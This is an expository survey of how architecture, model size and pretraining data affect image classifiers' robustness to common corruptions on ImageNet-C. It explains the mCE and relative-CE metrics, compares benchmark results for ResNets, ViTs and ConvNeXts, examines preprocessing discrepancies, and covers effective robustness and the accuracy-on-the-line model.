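# How architecture, model scale and pretraining data affect corruption robustness

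## Image corruptions, how errors on them are scored, and the models compared

Corruption robustness is the ability of an image classifier to keep naming the right object when a picture is noisy, blurred, foggy or heavily compressed. An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Common corruptions happen unintentionally, such as when the light is poor, the camera moves or someone saves the file too small. They differ from adversarial examples, which an attacker alters, often invisibly, to fool a network. Corruption robustness is an average over ordinary damage rather than a measure of the worst case, as adversarial robustness is. Classifiers lose a good deal of accuracy on corrupted pictures, and researchers have studied how much the loss depends on the network's design, its number of parameters (the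 adjustable numbers that training sets) and the images used to train it.

### ImageNet-C

Most of the evidence comes from one test set, ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They started with the ImageNet validation set, 50,000 photographs held back from training that show 1,000 kinds of object. They applied 15 corruptions to each photograph, each at five severities, which produced 75 corrupted versions of every photograph.

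The 15 types fall into four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper specks.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion, and zoom, which occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic transformation (which stretches or squeezes small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression.

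The groups damage a picture in different ways. Noise adds fine detail that was not in the scene, while blur removes fine detail. Papers don't all group the corruptions the same way. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) puts brightness under digital instead of weather, so a "weather" average in one paper may not cover the same types as in another.

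Severity ranges from barely noticeable to extreme. Many of the corruption programs also vary at random within a severity level, so each foggy image, for example, gets its own fog pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved every image as a lightly compressed JPEG, so a "Gaussian noise" image also has slight compression damage. They asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruption types, because a network trained on them will look more robust than it is. For tuning, they supplied four other types: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. The 15 synthetic corruptions can't represent every problem that affects real photographs, and later groups have built companion sets with other corruptions, but ImageNet-C remains the common benchmark.

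### Corruption error and relative corruption error

The simplest score is robust accuracy, the share of corrupted images that a model classifies correctly, averaged over types and severities. Its weakness is that some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, the 2012 convolutional network that began the current era of computer vision, gets 56.5% of images wrong under the brightness corruption and 92.3% wrong under impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors on each type by AlexNet's errors on it. Write $E_{s,c}$ for the model's error rate on corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error for that type is

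$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the plain average of the 15 values:

$$\mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c$$

Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by construction. The relative corruption error replaces each error rate by its rise above the error on clean images:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

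As a hypothetical example, suppose a model's errors on one corruption type are 20, 25, 35, 50 and 65% over the five severities, and AlexNet's are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95%. These sum to 195 and 395, so the model's corruption error is 195/395, or 49%. The relative corruption error subtracts each network's clean error at every severity before dividing. If the clean error is 20% for the model and 43.5% for AlexNet, this leaves 195 − 100 = 95 and 395 − 217.5 = 177.5, so the relative corruption error is 95/177.5, or 54%.

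Hendrycks and Dietterich printed the formula without the brackets, so a reader could think the clean error is subtracted only once instead of at each severity. Wang and colleagues include them, and the published scores fit only that version. For example, ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, has a corruption error of 80% on Gaussian noise. AlexNet's average error on the same images is 88.6%, so ResNet-50 misclassifies about 71% of them, which is 47 points above its clean error of 23.9%. AlexNet's error rises by 45 points, and 47/45 gives the 104% that Hendrycks and Dietterich report. ResNet-50 therefore makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on noisy images, but its error rises slightly more between clean and noisy images.

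Dividing by AlexNet's error gives extra weight to the corruption types that AlexNet handled best, such as brightness and JPEG compression. Relative corruption error divides by the rise in AlexNet's error, which can be small. Under JPEG compression AlexNet's error rises by only 17 points, so ResNet-50's rise of about 23 points becomes a relative corruption error of 132%. A weak classifier can also get a good relative score because it had little accuracy to lose.

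### Three ways to process an image

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet, or residual network, a convolutional network that slides small learned filters across the image. ResNet-50 takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer applies 64 filters, each 7 pixels square, in steps of two pixels. A pooling layer then keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which leaves a grid of 56 by 56 positions. Sixteen blocks follow in four stages, and each stage after the first halves the grid's width and height, down to 7 by 7. Each block applies three layers of small filters and adds its own input to the result, $y = F(x) + x$, so its layers only have to compute a correction to the input. This shortcut makes very deep networks trainable. After the last block, the network averages over the grid and scores the 1,000 categories.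 Because each filter covers only a small neighbourhood, the network needs many layers to combine information from distant parts of the image.

The vision transformer, or ViT, described by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts a picture into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, which gives 196 patches for a 224-pixel image. One linear layer turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position. The patches then pass through a stack of identical layers, 12 of them in the smallest standard model. In the self-attention part of a layer, each patch's new vector is a weighted mixture of all the patches' vectors, and the network computes the weights from those vectors. A small two-layer network then processes each patch separately. An extra vector, not tied to any patch, collects the information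 used for classification. The three standard sizes, Base, Large and Huge, have 86, 307 and 632 million parameters, and a name such as ViT-L/16 gives the size and the patch width. Very little in this design encodes that neighbouring pixels belong together, so the network has to learn such relations from data. When trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularization (measures against memorizing the training images), ViTs were a few points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. With 14 to 300 million training images, they matched or exceeded the ResNets' accuracy.

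ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with a layout borrowed from transformers, but it uses no attention. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) started with a ResNet-50 and changed it step by step to be more like Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. The smallest ConvNeXt cuts the image into patches 4 pixels wide and passes them through 18 blocks in four stages, with separate layers between the stages that shrink the grid. Each block first applies a filter 7 positions wide to every channel separately. A channel is one layer of the network's internal picture. The block then mixes the channels at each position, expanding them fourfold and shrinking them again. It has only one normalization step and one nonlinear function, while a ResNet block has three of each. The finished network reached 82.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet, against 81.3% for a Swin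 that uses the same amount of computation.

### Training sets, fine-tuning and linear probes

ImageNet-1k, the usual starting point, has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 mutually exclusive categories. It is a subset of ImageNet-21k (some papers write 22k), which has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories (Ridnik, Noy and colleagues, 2021, *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses*). Each ImageNet-21k image has one label, but the labels overlap, so one picture of a cow may be labelled "cow" and another "animal".

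JFT is Google's private image dataset. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) used a version with 300 million images and 18,291 categories. An algorithm assigned the labels from web signals and user feedback, and about 20% of them are wrong. For example, some tortoise-shell glasses are labelled "tortoise". *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) used a later version with nearly 3 billion images and around 30,000 categories.

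Image-text datasets pair each image with the caption that accompanied it on the web, instead of a category label. *LAION-5B* (2022) introduced an open dataset of 5.85 billion such pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English, filtered with CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images to captions. Self-supervised pretraining uses only the images, ignoring any labels.

ImageNet-C consists of corrupted ImageNet validation images, so a web-scale training set might contain the originals. Researchers usually search for near-duplicates and remove them. *Scaling Vision Transformers*, for example, removed 927,000 of its 3 billion training images. Sun and colleagues found that ImageNet's own training set also contains near-duplicates of 890 of the 50,000 validation images, although removing duplicates made no significant difference to their results.

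A network pretrained on one of the large datasets must be adapted to predict ImageNet's 1,000 categories. In fine-tuning, researchers replace its output layer and continue training all the weights on ImageNet-1k, often with larger images than in pretraining. In a linear probe, they freeze the pretrained weights and train only a linear classifier on the network's outputs. A probe tests the features learned in pretraining, whereas a robustness score after fine-tuning reflects both stages of training.

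### Why released models are hard to compare

Classifiers that are more accurate on clean images usually make fewer errors on corrupted ones too. In the first ImageNet-C results, mCE fell from 100% for AlexNet to 76.7% for ResNet-50, but relative mCE rose from 100% to 105%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that higher accuracy explained most of the improvement in mCE and that robustness "in itself has barely changed". A lower mCE therefore does not by itself show that an architecture loses less accuracy when images are corrupted.

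Newer designs, moreover, seldom arrive alone. They tend to come with more parameters, more data and stronger augmentation, which is the practice of altering training images at random. The robustness results that Liu and colleagues published for ConvNeXt show how the changes pile up:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Training data | Image width (pixels) | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
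| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | ImageNet-1k | 224 | 76.1% | 76.7% |
| Swin-T | 28.3 | ImageNet-1k | 224 | 81.2% | 62.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6 | ImageNet-1k | 224 | 82.1% | 53.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.6 | ImageNet-1k | 224 | 83.8% | 46.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.6 | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 384 | 86.8% | 43.1% |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 350.2 | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 384 | 87.8% | 38.8% |

From the first row to the last, mCE halves and clean accuracy rises by almost 12 points, while the number of parameters grows nearly fourteenfold and the images get larger. The two ConvNeXt-B rows have the same design and model size but differ in both data and image width. Model size is nearly the only change from ConvNeXt-T to the smaller-image ConvNeXt-B and from the larger-image ConvNeXt-B to ConvNeXt-XL, but clean accuracy still rises, by 1.7 points and 1 point respectively.

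ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T are close in size and trained on the same images, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of design because their training recipes differ. The ResNet-50 in the table is the old version, trained for 90 passes through the data with light augmentation. ConvNeXt-T had 300 passes and a heavy mix of blended, cut-and-pasted, distorted and partly erased images. When Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with a similar recipe, its clean accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8%, which is nearly half of the gap to ConvNeXt-T. They did not publish an mCE for the retrained version, but a survey by Wang and colleagues suggests that training may affect mCE too. They measured an mCE of 68.0% for a ResNet-50 with 80.1% clean accuracy, almost nine points lower than the 76.7% that the same architecture scored in 2019.

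Researchers have tried to separate these effects in several ways. The broadest is to test many existing models. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested 55 ImageNet models, some of which they trained themselves, in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*. Such surveys help people choose a model to download, but they are a poor guide to why it does well. Researchers can also compare released models at equal clean accuracy, or compute their effective robustness, which is the accuracy under a distribution shift beyond what clean accuracy predicts. Both methods account for differences in clean accuracy but not for differences in data and augmentation.

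To isolate the effect of architecture, a team has to train the competing networks itself, on the same data with the same recipe. The resulting models fall short of the best available, an objection Liu, Dong and colleagues raised to an earlier benchmark called RobustART. A shared recipe may also suit one architecture better than another, which is a concern with ViTs because they need more regularization than ResNets.

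Experiments that change a single component, or that vary model size and training data separately, give the strongest evidence about causes. Their findings apply less broadly, because a component's effect can depend on the rest of the model. When Liu, Mao and colleagues designed ConvNeXt, moving the spatial filter to the front of the block lowered clean accuracy from 80.6% to 79.9%, and widening that filter from 3×3 to 7×7 brought it back to 80.6%. Tested alone, the first change would have looked like a mistake, but they made it so that the block could use wide filters with less computation.

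## Surveys of released models: corruption error by architecture and size

Comparing architectures takes the least compute when researchers download networks that other people have trained and run them all on ImageNet-C. One group can test dozens or even hundreds of models this way, including some it would never have the resources to train, but it can't control the training recipe, image size or training data.

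### ViT against BiT

In an early study of this kind, *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, Paul and Chen (2021) compared ViT with BiT (Big Transfer), a family of enlarged ResNets with different normalization layers. In a name such as BiT-R152x4, 152 is the number of layers and x4 means four times the standard width. BiT was a sensible comparison because both families had long pretraining on large datasets such as ImageNet-21k.

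Paul and Chen first tested both families on 19 corruption types, the standard 15 and four extra, at the highest severity only. ViTs had higher average accuracy than BiTs of comparable size and led on every corruption except contrast. On the standard mCE, ViT-L/16 scored 45.5% and BiT-R101x3 scored 58.3%, although the BiT had more parameters (388 million against 305 million) and nearly the same published clean accuracy (84.7% against 85.2%). ViT-L/16 also beat a model trained with a combination of two kinds of augmentation designed for corruption robustness, which scored 53.6%. Paul and Chen attributed this to self-attention and to longer pretraining on more data.

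### Networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone

Wang and colleagues ran 24 networks trained only on ImageNet-1k through one evaluation framework, which holds the training data constant but not the recipe or the image size. This is a selection from their results, ordered by size:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeNeXt-B | 18.5 | 83.0% | 58.1% | 53.2% |
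| ResNeXt-50 | 25.1 | 79.7% | 44.5% | 69.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 80.1% | 46.4% | 68.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 28.6 | 81.9% | 56.4% | 55.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 44.6 | 81.9% | 55.4% | 56.7% |
| MViTv2-B | 51.5 | 84.2% | 65.3% | 44.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2 | 82.6% | 55.1% | 57.0% |
| MaxViT-S | 68.9 | 84.4% | 61.4% | 49.1% |
| VOLO-D3 | 86.3 | 85.2% | 62.7% | 46.9% |
| MaxViT-B | 119.5 | 84.9% | 63.5% | 46.5% |
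| ResNeXt-101 | 126.9 | 82.2% | 58.6% | 52.9% |
| MaxViT-L | 211.8 | 84.9% | 63.8% | 46.0% |
| MViTv2-L | 218.0 | 85.1% | 67.2% | 41.9% |
| VOLO-D5 | 295.5 | 86.1% | 66.1% | 42.9% |

ResNeXt is a ResNet whose blocks split their filters into parallel groups. MViTv2, MaxViT and VOLO are transformers that limit the computation used for attention in different ways, and EdgeNeXt is a small model that combines convolution and attention.

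Transformers have the three lowest mCEs. Size can't be the whole reason, as Wang and colleagues argued, since ResNeXt-101 is slightly larger than MaxViT-B but has an mCE six points higher. But MaxViT-B is also 2.7 points more accurate on clean images, so the pair doesn't show that attention itself protects against corruption. Which transformer does best depends on the test set. MViTv2-L does best on ImageNet-C, MaxViT-L on ImageNet-C̄, a companion set of ten corruptions chosen to look unlike the original ones, and VOLO-D5 on ImageNet-3DCC, whose corruptions account for the geometry of the scene.

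Wang and colleagues plotted mCE against parameter count for 35 networks, some of them pretrained on larger datasets. mCE fell roughly linearly up to about 100 million parameters and very little after that. In the MaxViT family, for example, going from S to B lowers mCE by 2.6 points, and going from B to L, which adds another 92 million parameters, lowers it by half a point.

This plateau is tentative. Only six of the 24 ImageNet-1k networks have more than 100 million parameters, and five of those are transformers from three families. Networks of similar size also differ widely in mCE. The five with 25 to 29 million parameters range from 55.5% to 69.8%. MViTv2-B, with 51 million parameters, has a lower mCE than MaxViT-L, with 212 million.

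Part of the flattening may come from measuring gains per added parameter. If every doubling of size lowered mCE by the same amount, the gain per added parameter would be four times smaller from 100 to 200 million than from 25 to 50 million. VOLO roughly fits this pattern, with mCE falling by 2.2 points from D3 to D4 (193 million parameters) and by another 1.8 from D4 to D5. MaxViT doesn't, because its two steps multiply the size by about the same factor and the second hardly lowers mCE. Its clean accuracy also stalls, at 84.9%, so the problem isn't specific to corrupted images.

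### A second benchmark and its different lesson

The 55-model benchmark of Liu, Dong and colleagues gives a friendlier picture of scale. They tested each network on ten image sets, one of them ImageNet-C, and reported 100% minus mCE so that higher would be better. Converted back to mCE, some of their results are:

| Family | Training data | Small | Base or medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | ImageNet-1k | 49.5% | 46.8% | 44.6% |
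| ConvNeXt | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 43.7% | 40.4% | 36.3% |
| ViT | ImageNet-1k | 68.0% | 65.7% | 64.6% |
| ViT | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 52.9% | 42.5% | 34.7% |
| Swin | ImageNet-1k | 54.9% | 54.4% | not tested |
| Swin | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 49.4% | 43.6% | 38.7% |
| XCiT | ImageNet-1k | 49.9% | 49.5% | 49.8% |

Liu, Dong and colleagues concluded that larger models are usually more robust than smaller ones in the same family, and that pretraining on ImageNet-21k greatly improves robustness. Pretraining lowered mCE by 30 points for ViT-L and 8 points for ConvNeXt-L. The ViT-L comparison favors pretraining because the model trained on ImageNet-1k alone was weak, with only 75.2% clean accuracy.

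Self-supervised pretraining also reduced corruption error, but by less. A ViT-L pretrained with masked autoencoding (MAE), in which the model learns to fill in hidden patches of an image, reached 43.8%. A ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo v3, which trains a network to match altered views of the same picture, had an error of 73.9%, against 76.7% for the ordinary version, even though the MoCo v3 model's clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower.

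Their claim about size has exceptions, which they acknowledge. They support it with an average over all ten image sets, three of which contain no deliberate shift. On that average, the ViT-L trained from scratch is slightly worse than the ViT-B (35.4% against 35.8%). On ImageNet-C, XCiT, a transformer that mixes information across channels instead of patches, does not improve when its size quadruples. So the plateau that Wang and colleagues describe also appears in this benchmark, at least for one family.

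The two groups mostly agree on the facts but asked different questions. Liu, Dong and colleagues asked whether larger models and more data reduce corruption error, and found that they usually do. Wang and colleagues accept this in their conclusion, but judged the improvement not worth the extra computation. Someone choosing a network for a small device needs that judgement, but it is of little use for estimating how low corruption error can go when the amount of computation doesn't matter.

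The benefit of a larger model may depend on the training data. In the table above, the large ConvNeXt has four times as many parameters as the small one. Its mCE is 4.9 points lower with ImageNet-1k training and 7.4 points lower with ImageNet-21k pretraining. Among the pretrained networks that Wang and colleagues tested, BEiTv2, a ViT pretrained on masked images, still gained nine points between 87 and 304 million parameters. A plateau measured on networks trained on 1.28 million images may be partly due to a shortage of images.

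The groups also disagree on architecture, and their choice of models affects the comparison. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that the best network trained normally on ImageNet-1k was a convolutional one, ConvNeXt-L. Wang and colleagues included only the smallest ConvNeXt in their ImageNet-1k comparison. ConvNeXt-L's 44.6% would have placed it fourth there, almost level with MViTv2-B. Liu, Dong and colleagues guessed that patch-based input, wider filters and fewer activation and normalization layers matter more than self-attention. Their benchmark can't test this guess because ConvNeXt has all of these features at once.

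### One network, several scores

The two benchmarks overlap, and where they do, the numbers often fail to match. Clean accuracy stands in brackets after each mCE:

| Network | Training data | Wang and colleagues | Liu, Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 68.0% (80.1%) | 76.7% (75.9%) |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet-1k | 57.0% (82.6%) | 69.3% (78.2%) |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 47.1% (85.5%) | 40.4% (85.8%) |
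| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 47.1% (86.3%) | 36.3% (86.6%) |
| Swin-L | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 41.7% (85.8%) | 38.7% (86.3%) |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 61.8% (78.0%) | 42.5% (84.6%) |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 39.7% (84.4%) | 34.7% (85.8%) |

The ResNet rows are the easiest to explain, since their higher clean accuracies suggest newer training recipes. The two ResNet-152s differ by 12 points of mCE, more than the 8 points between ResNet-152 and MaxViT-S in the first table.

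The ConvNeXt rows are stranger, because the groups' clean accuracies agree to within 0.3 points but their mCEs differ by 7 points for the base model and 11 for the large one. Different weight files or a different treatment of the corrupted images could explain this, but the cause isn't established. The discrepancy affects the comparison of sizes, since going from ConvNeXt-B to ConvNeXt-L doesn't improve mCE in one benchmark and improves it by four points in the other. Paul and Chen also reported an mCE of 45.5% for a ViT-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which brings the number of published values for that model to three.

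### Input preprocessing

One known source of such discrepancies is how evaluators prepare the images. The standard routine resizes each image to 256 by 256 pixels, crops the central 224 by 224, and normalizes the pixel values with the training set's mean and standard deviation. The software library timm, from which many researchers download pretrained networks, recommends a specific routine for each network. Pinto and colleagues (2022) tried both approaches in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*.

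Pinto and colleagues' conclusions about ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin stayed the same with the recommended routine, but BiT did much better. The clean accuracy of BiT-R152x4 rose from 78.2% to 84.5% with no change to its weights. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because ResNets misclassify them, the small BiT-R50x1 rose to 26.9%, ahead of ViT-B/16 at 23.3%. Pinto and colleagues still used the standard routine for their main results, because they wanted the same procedure for every model and because tuning the routine for each one without overfitting to the test images would have required cross-validation. However, a uniform routine handicaps a network that its makers tuned for different input.

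The BiT results of Wang and colleagues appear to suffer from this handicap. No source says so, and the inference rests on clean accuracy:

| Network | Wang and colleagues | Pinto and colleagues, recommended routine |
|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 73.6% | 80.1% |
| BiT-R101x1 | 76.0% | 82.0% |
| BiT-R152x4 | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | 84.4% | 84.3% |

All three BiTs score 6 points or slightly more below the results with the recommended preprocessing routine, and the largest almost exactly matches the 78.2% that Pinto and colleagues measured with the standard routine. The two ViTs are within 0.2 points of the results with the recommended routine, so preprocessing probably doesn't explain the ViT-B/16's lower score. Liu, Dong and colleagues more likely got 84.6% from a ViT-B because they used different weights.

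BiT did better on other shifted image sets under the recommended routine, so the 58.9% mCE that Wang and colleagues list for BiT-R152x4 is probably too high. The comparison of routines didn't include ImageNet-C, so how much the BiTs' mCE would improve is unknown. BiT-R152x4 is by far their largest network, with 937 million parameters, and its poor score makes size look less useful than it is. Their remark that fine-tuned BiTs, even much bigger ones, do worse than a small distilled BiT is based on the same BiT results. Even with better preprocessing, BiT-R152x4 would not be strong evidence for the benefit of size, because its 84.5% accuracy still trails the 85.5% of ConvNeXt-B, which has less than a tenth of the parameters. The preprocessing problem doesn't affect the plateau among networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone, because none of them is a BiT.

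The older ViT and BiT comparison may have the same weakness. Paul and Chen copied their clean accuracies from earlier papers, so we can't use those figures to check how they prepared the images for the corruption tests. Their BiT-R101x3 had about the same mCE as the apparently handicapped BiT-R152x4, which is a reason to suspect the same problem but doesn't prove it.

### Bigger collections

Testing more models averages out only random errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı et al., 2025) evaluated 326 released models, far more than the other benchmarks. Its robustness score is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, so a model that keeps all its accuracy on corrupted images scores 1. Despite this division, the score still correlates with clean accuracy across these models, with a rank correlation of 0.62. Its rank correlation with parameter count is 0.44.

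Hesse and colleagues also compared subsets of models that differ in fewer ways. In 16 transformer pairs of equal average size, ImageNet-21k training raised the score from 0.69 to 0.75. In 14 convolutional pairs it rose from 0.67 to 0.71, which was not statistically significant. They then matched 46 transformers with 46 convolutional networks from 2020 or later, each pair within a million parameters of each other. Both groups averaged 81% clean accuracy, but the transformers scored 0.69 and the convolutional networks 0.62. They advise caution with this last result because they had less control over other variables in that comparison.

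One result from Hesse and colleagues looks wrong. They tested 19 architectures in versions trained with A1, A2 and A3, three modern recipes that differ mainly in training length. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but the corruption score fell from 0.50 for the ordinary versions to between 0.04 and 0.06. They suggested that the recipes encourage overfitting to the training distribution. But a score of 0.06 at 80% clean accuracy means that a network classifies about 5% of corrupted images correctly, compared with roughly 21% for AlexNet. The ResNet-50 with 80.1% clean accuracy that Wang and colleagues tested, which must also have had a modern recipe, has a score of 0.58. A fault in preparing the images for these weights seems at least as plausible as a recipe that destroys nearly all robustness. These versions make up 57 of the 326 models, so any such fault would also distort the correlations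 for the whole collection.

Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, concluded from 12 models that architecture matters more than size or clean accuracy. Unlike Hesse and colleagues, who used every ImageNet-C corruption, they tested only one, lines drawn across the picture. Swin-T, with 28 million parameters, classified 55% of the images with lines correctly, while a ResNeXt-101 with 83 million parameters and higher clean accuracy got 52%. This is a counterexample to the idea that larger models are always more robust, but one corruption is too few to rank architectures.

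Comparing released models within one family gives a cleaner test of size. *CNS-Bench* (2025) did this with DeiT3, a series of ViTs, using image changes of gradually increasing strength rather than ImageNet-C. Larger DeiT3 models lost less accuracy under these changes, but they were also more accurate on unchanged images. The partial correlation between size and accuracy on changed images, controlling for clean accuracy, was −0.36. The larger models' advantage came with their higher clean accuracy, and among models of equal clean accuracy, those with more parameters tended to do slightly worse.

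## Corruption error among released models of equal clean accuracy

The first ImageNet-C results showed that a model can have a low mCE largely because its clean accuracy is high. Clean accuracy varies widely in surveys of released models, from 75.6% to 86.1% among the 24 ImageNet-1k networks of Wang and colleagues. To correct for this, researchers estimate how much accuracy a model should keep on corrupted images given its clean accuracy.

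### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical models. One correctly classifies 80% of ordinary test images and 75% of images in a shifted test set, which differs systematically from the training data. The other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted set, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first.

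To judge such drops, they needed to know how many points an ordinary model loses at each level of clean accuracy. They took 78 "standard" networks, trained on ImageNet-1k without any robustness technique, and fitted a line that predicts shifted accuracy from clean accuracy. They fitted it to logits rather than raw accuracies:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 90% becomes 2.20. Accuracy can't pass 100%, and the logit stretches the scale near its ends, so a straight line fits better. If $x$ is a model's clean accuracy, the fitted line gives its expected shifted accuracy $\beta(x)$:

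$$\operatorname{logit}(\beta(x)) = a + b\,\operatorname{logit}(x)$$

The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its actual accuracy on the shifted set minus the expected one:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f))$$

An ordinary model has an effective robustness near zero, however accurate it is.

High effective robustness doesn't make a model useful, because a training technique can raise it while lowering both clean and shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore added relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique brings to a given network. In their results, a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples with heavy noise added classifies 44.3% of clean and 29.8% of corrupted images correctly. AlexNet has higher clean accuracy but gets only 21.6% of corrupted images right, so the ResNet-50's effective robustness is positive.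 But an ordinary ResNet-50 gets 41.6% of corrupted images right, so the relative robustness is about −12 points. A ResNet-50 trained with two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, does well on both measures. It gets 58.3% of corrupted images right, and its clean accuracy is 75.8%, close to the ordinary version's 76.1%.

### How well the line fits corrupted images

Effective robustness is only as reliable as the fit of the line it is measured from. The fit reported by Taori and colleagues is close on natural shifts, where the test images are unaltered photographs from another source. For ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by the original ImageNet procedure, clean accuracy explains practically all the variation in accuracy among standard models ($r^2$ = 1.00). The $r^2$ is 0.95 for two other natural sets and 0.83 for a set of YouTube video frames.

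Corrupted images scatter more. Taori and colleagues published each model's average accuracy over 38 corruption settings, a broader mix than the 15 types of ImageNet-C. These pairs from their list have nearly equal clean accuracy:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 74.2% | 37.9% | +0.2 |
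| NASNet-Mobile | 74.1% | 44.8% | −0.3 |
| ResNet-50 adapted to larger test images | 79.0% | 43.3% | −0.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.0% | 52.1% | −0.2 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with adversarial examples in training | 85.1% | 68.9% | +0.7 |
| ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram images | 85.1% | 64.8% | +1.5 |

All six are convolutional networks. Within each pair, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 differs by less than a point, while accuracy on corrupted images differs by 4 to 9 points. In the last pair, the ResNeXt-101 was pretrained on a billion extra images, while the EfficientNet was trained only on ImageNet-1k. The ResNeXt-101 did slightly better on ImageNetV2 but worse on corrupted images. Across all nonstandard models, effective robustness on corruptions was only weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = 0.24).

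The same calculation can be done for ImageNet-C with the results of Wang and colleagues. A least-squares line fitted to the logits of clean and robust accuracy for their 24 ImageNet-1k networks has a slope of 1.393, an intercept of −1.854 and an $R^2$ of 0.87. Where the line predicts 66% robust accuracy, the typical network is about 2.6 points away from it. So clean accuracy predicts most of the differences on ImageNet-C, but much less precisely than on ImageNetV2.

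Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, studied when such lines appear. They trained and evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers, many of them on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. They used the probit, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, instead of the logit; the two have a similar effect. On a reproduction of the CIFAR-10 test set, changing a model's size, regularization, training time or number of training images moved it only along the line ($R^2$ = 0.99). They found the same on CIFAR-10 images with added fog. Under such a shift, a bigger model is more robust only to the extent that it is more accurate on clean images.

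Clean accuracy predicts corrupted accuracy better for some corruptions than for others. On CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images, the linear fit between the two has an $R^2$ of 0.99 for fog and 0.94 for brightness, but only 0.44 for Gaussian noise. Miller and colleagues also found that the linear fit was closer on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C for every corruption.

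They explained both the lines and the exceptions with a simple mathematical model. Suppose there are two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and an image $x$ is a point in $d$ dimensions, normally distributed around $\mu y$ with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ is right when $\theta^\top x$ has the same sign as $y$, so its accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

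where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the shift change the mean to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and the standard deviation to $\gamma\sigma$. (This $\beta$ is a constant, unrelated to the fitted line above.) Substituting gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}') = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

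In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$, so the last term is close to zero. Every classifier then falls on the same line, with slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

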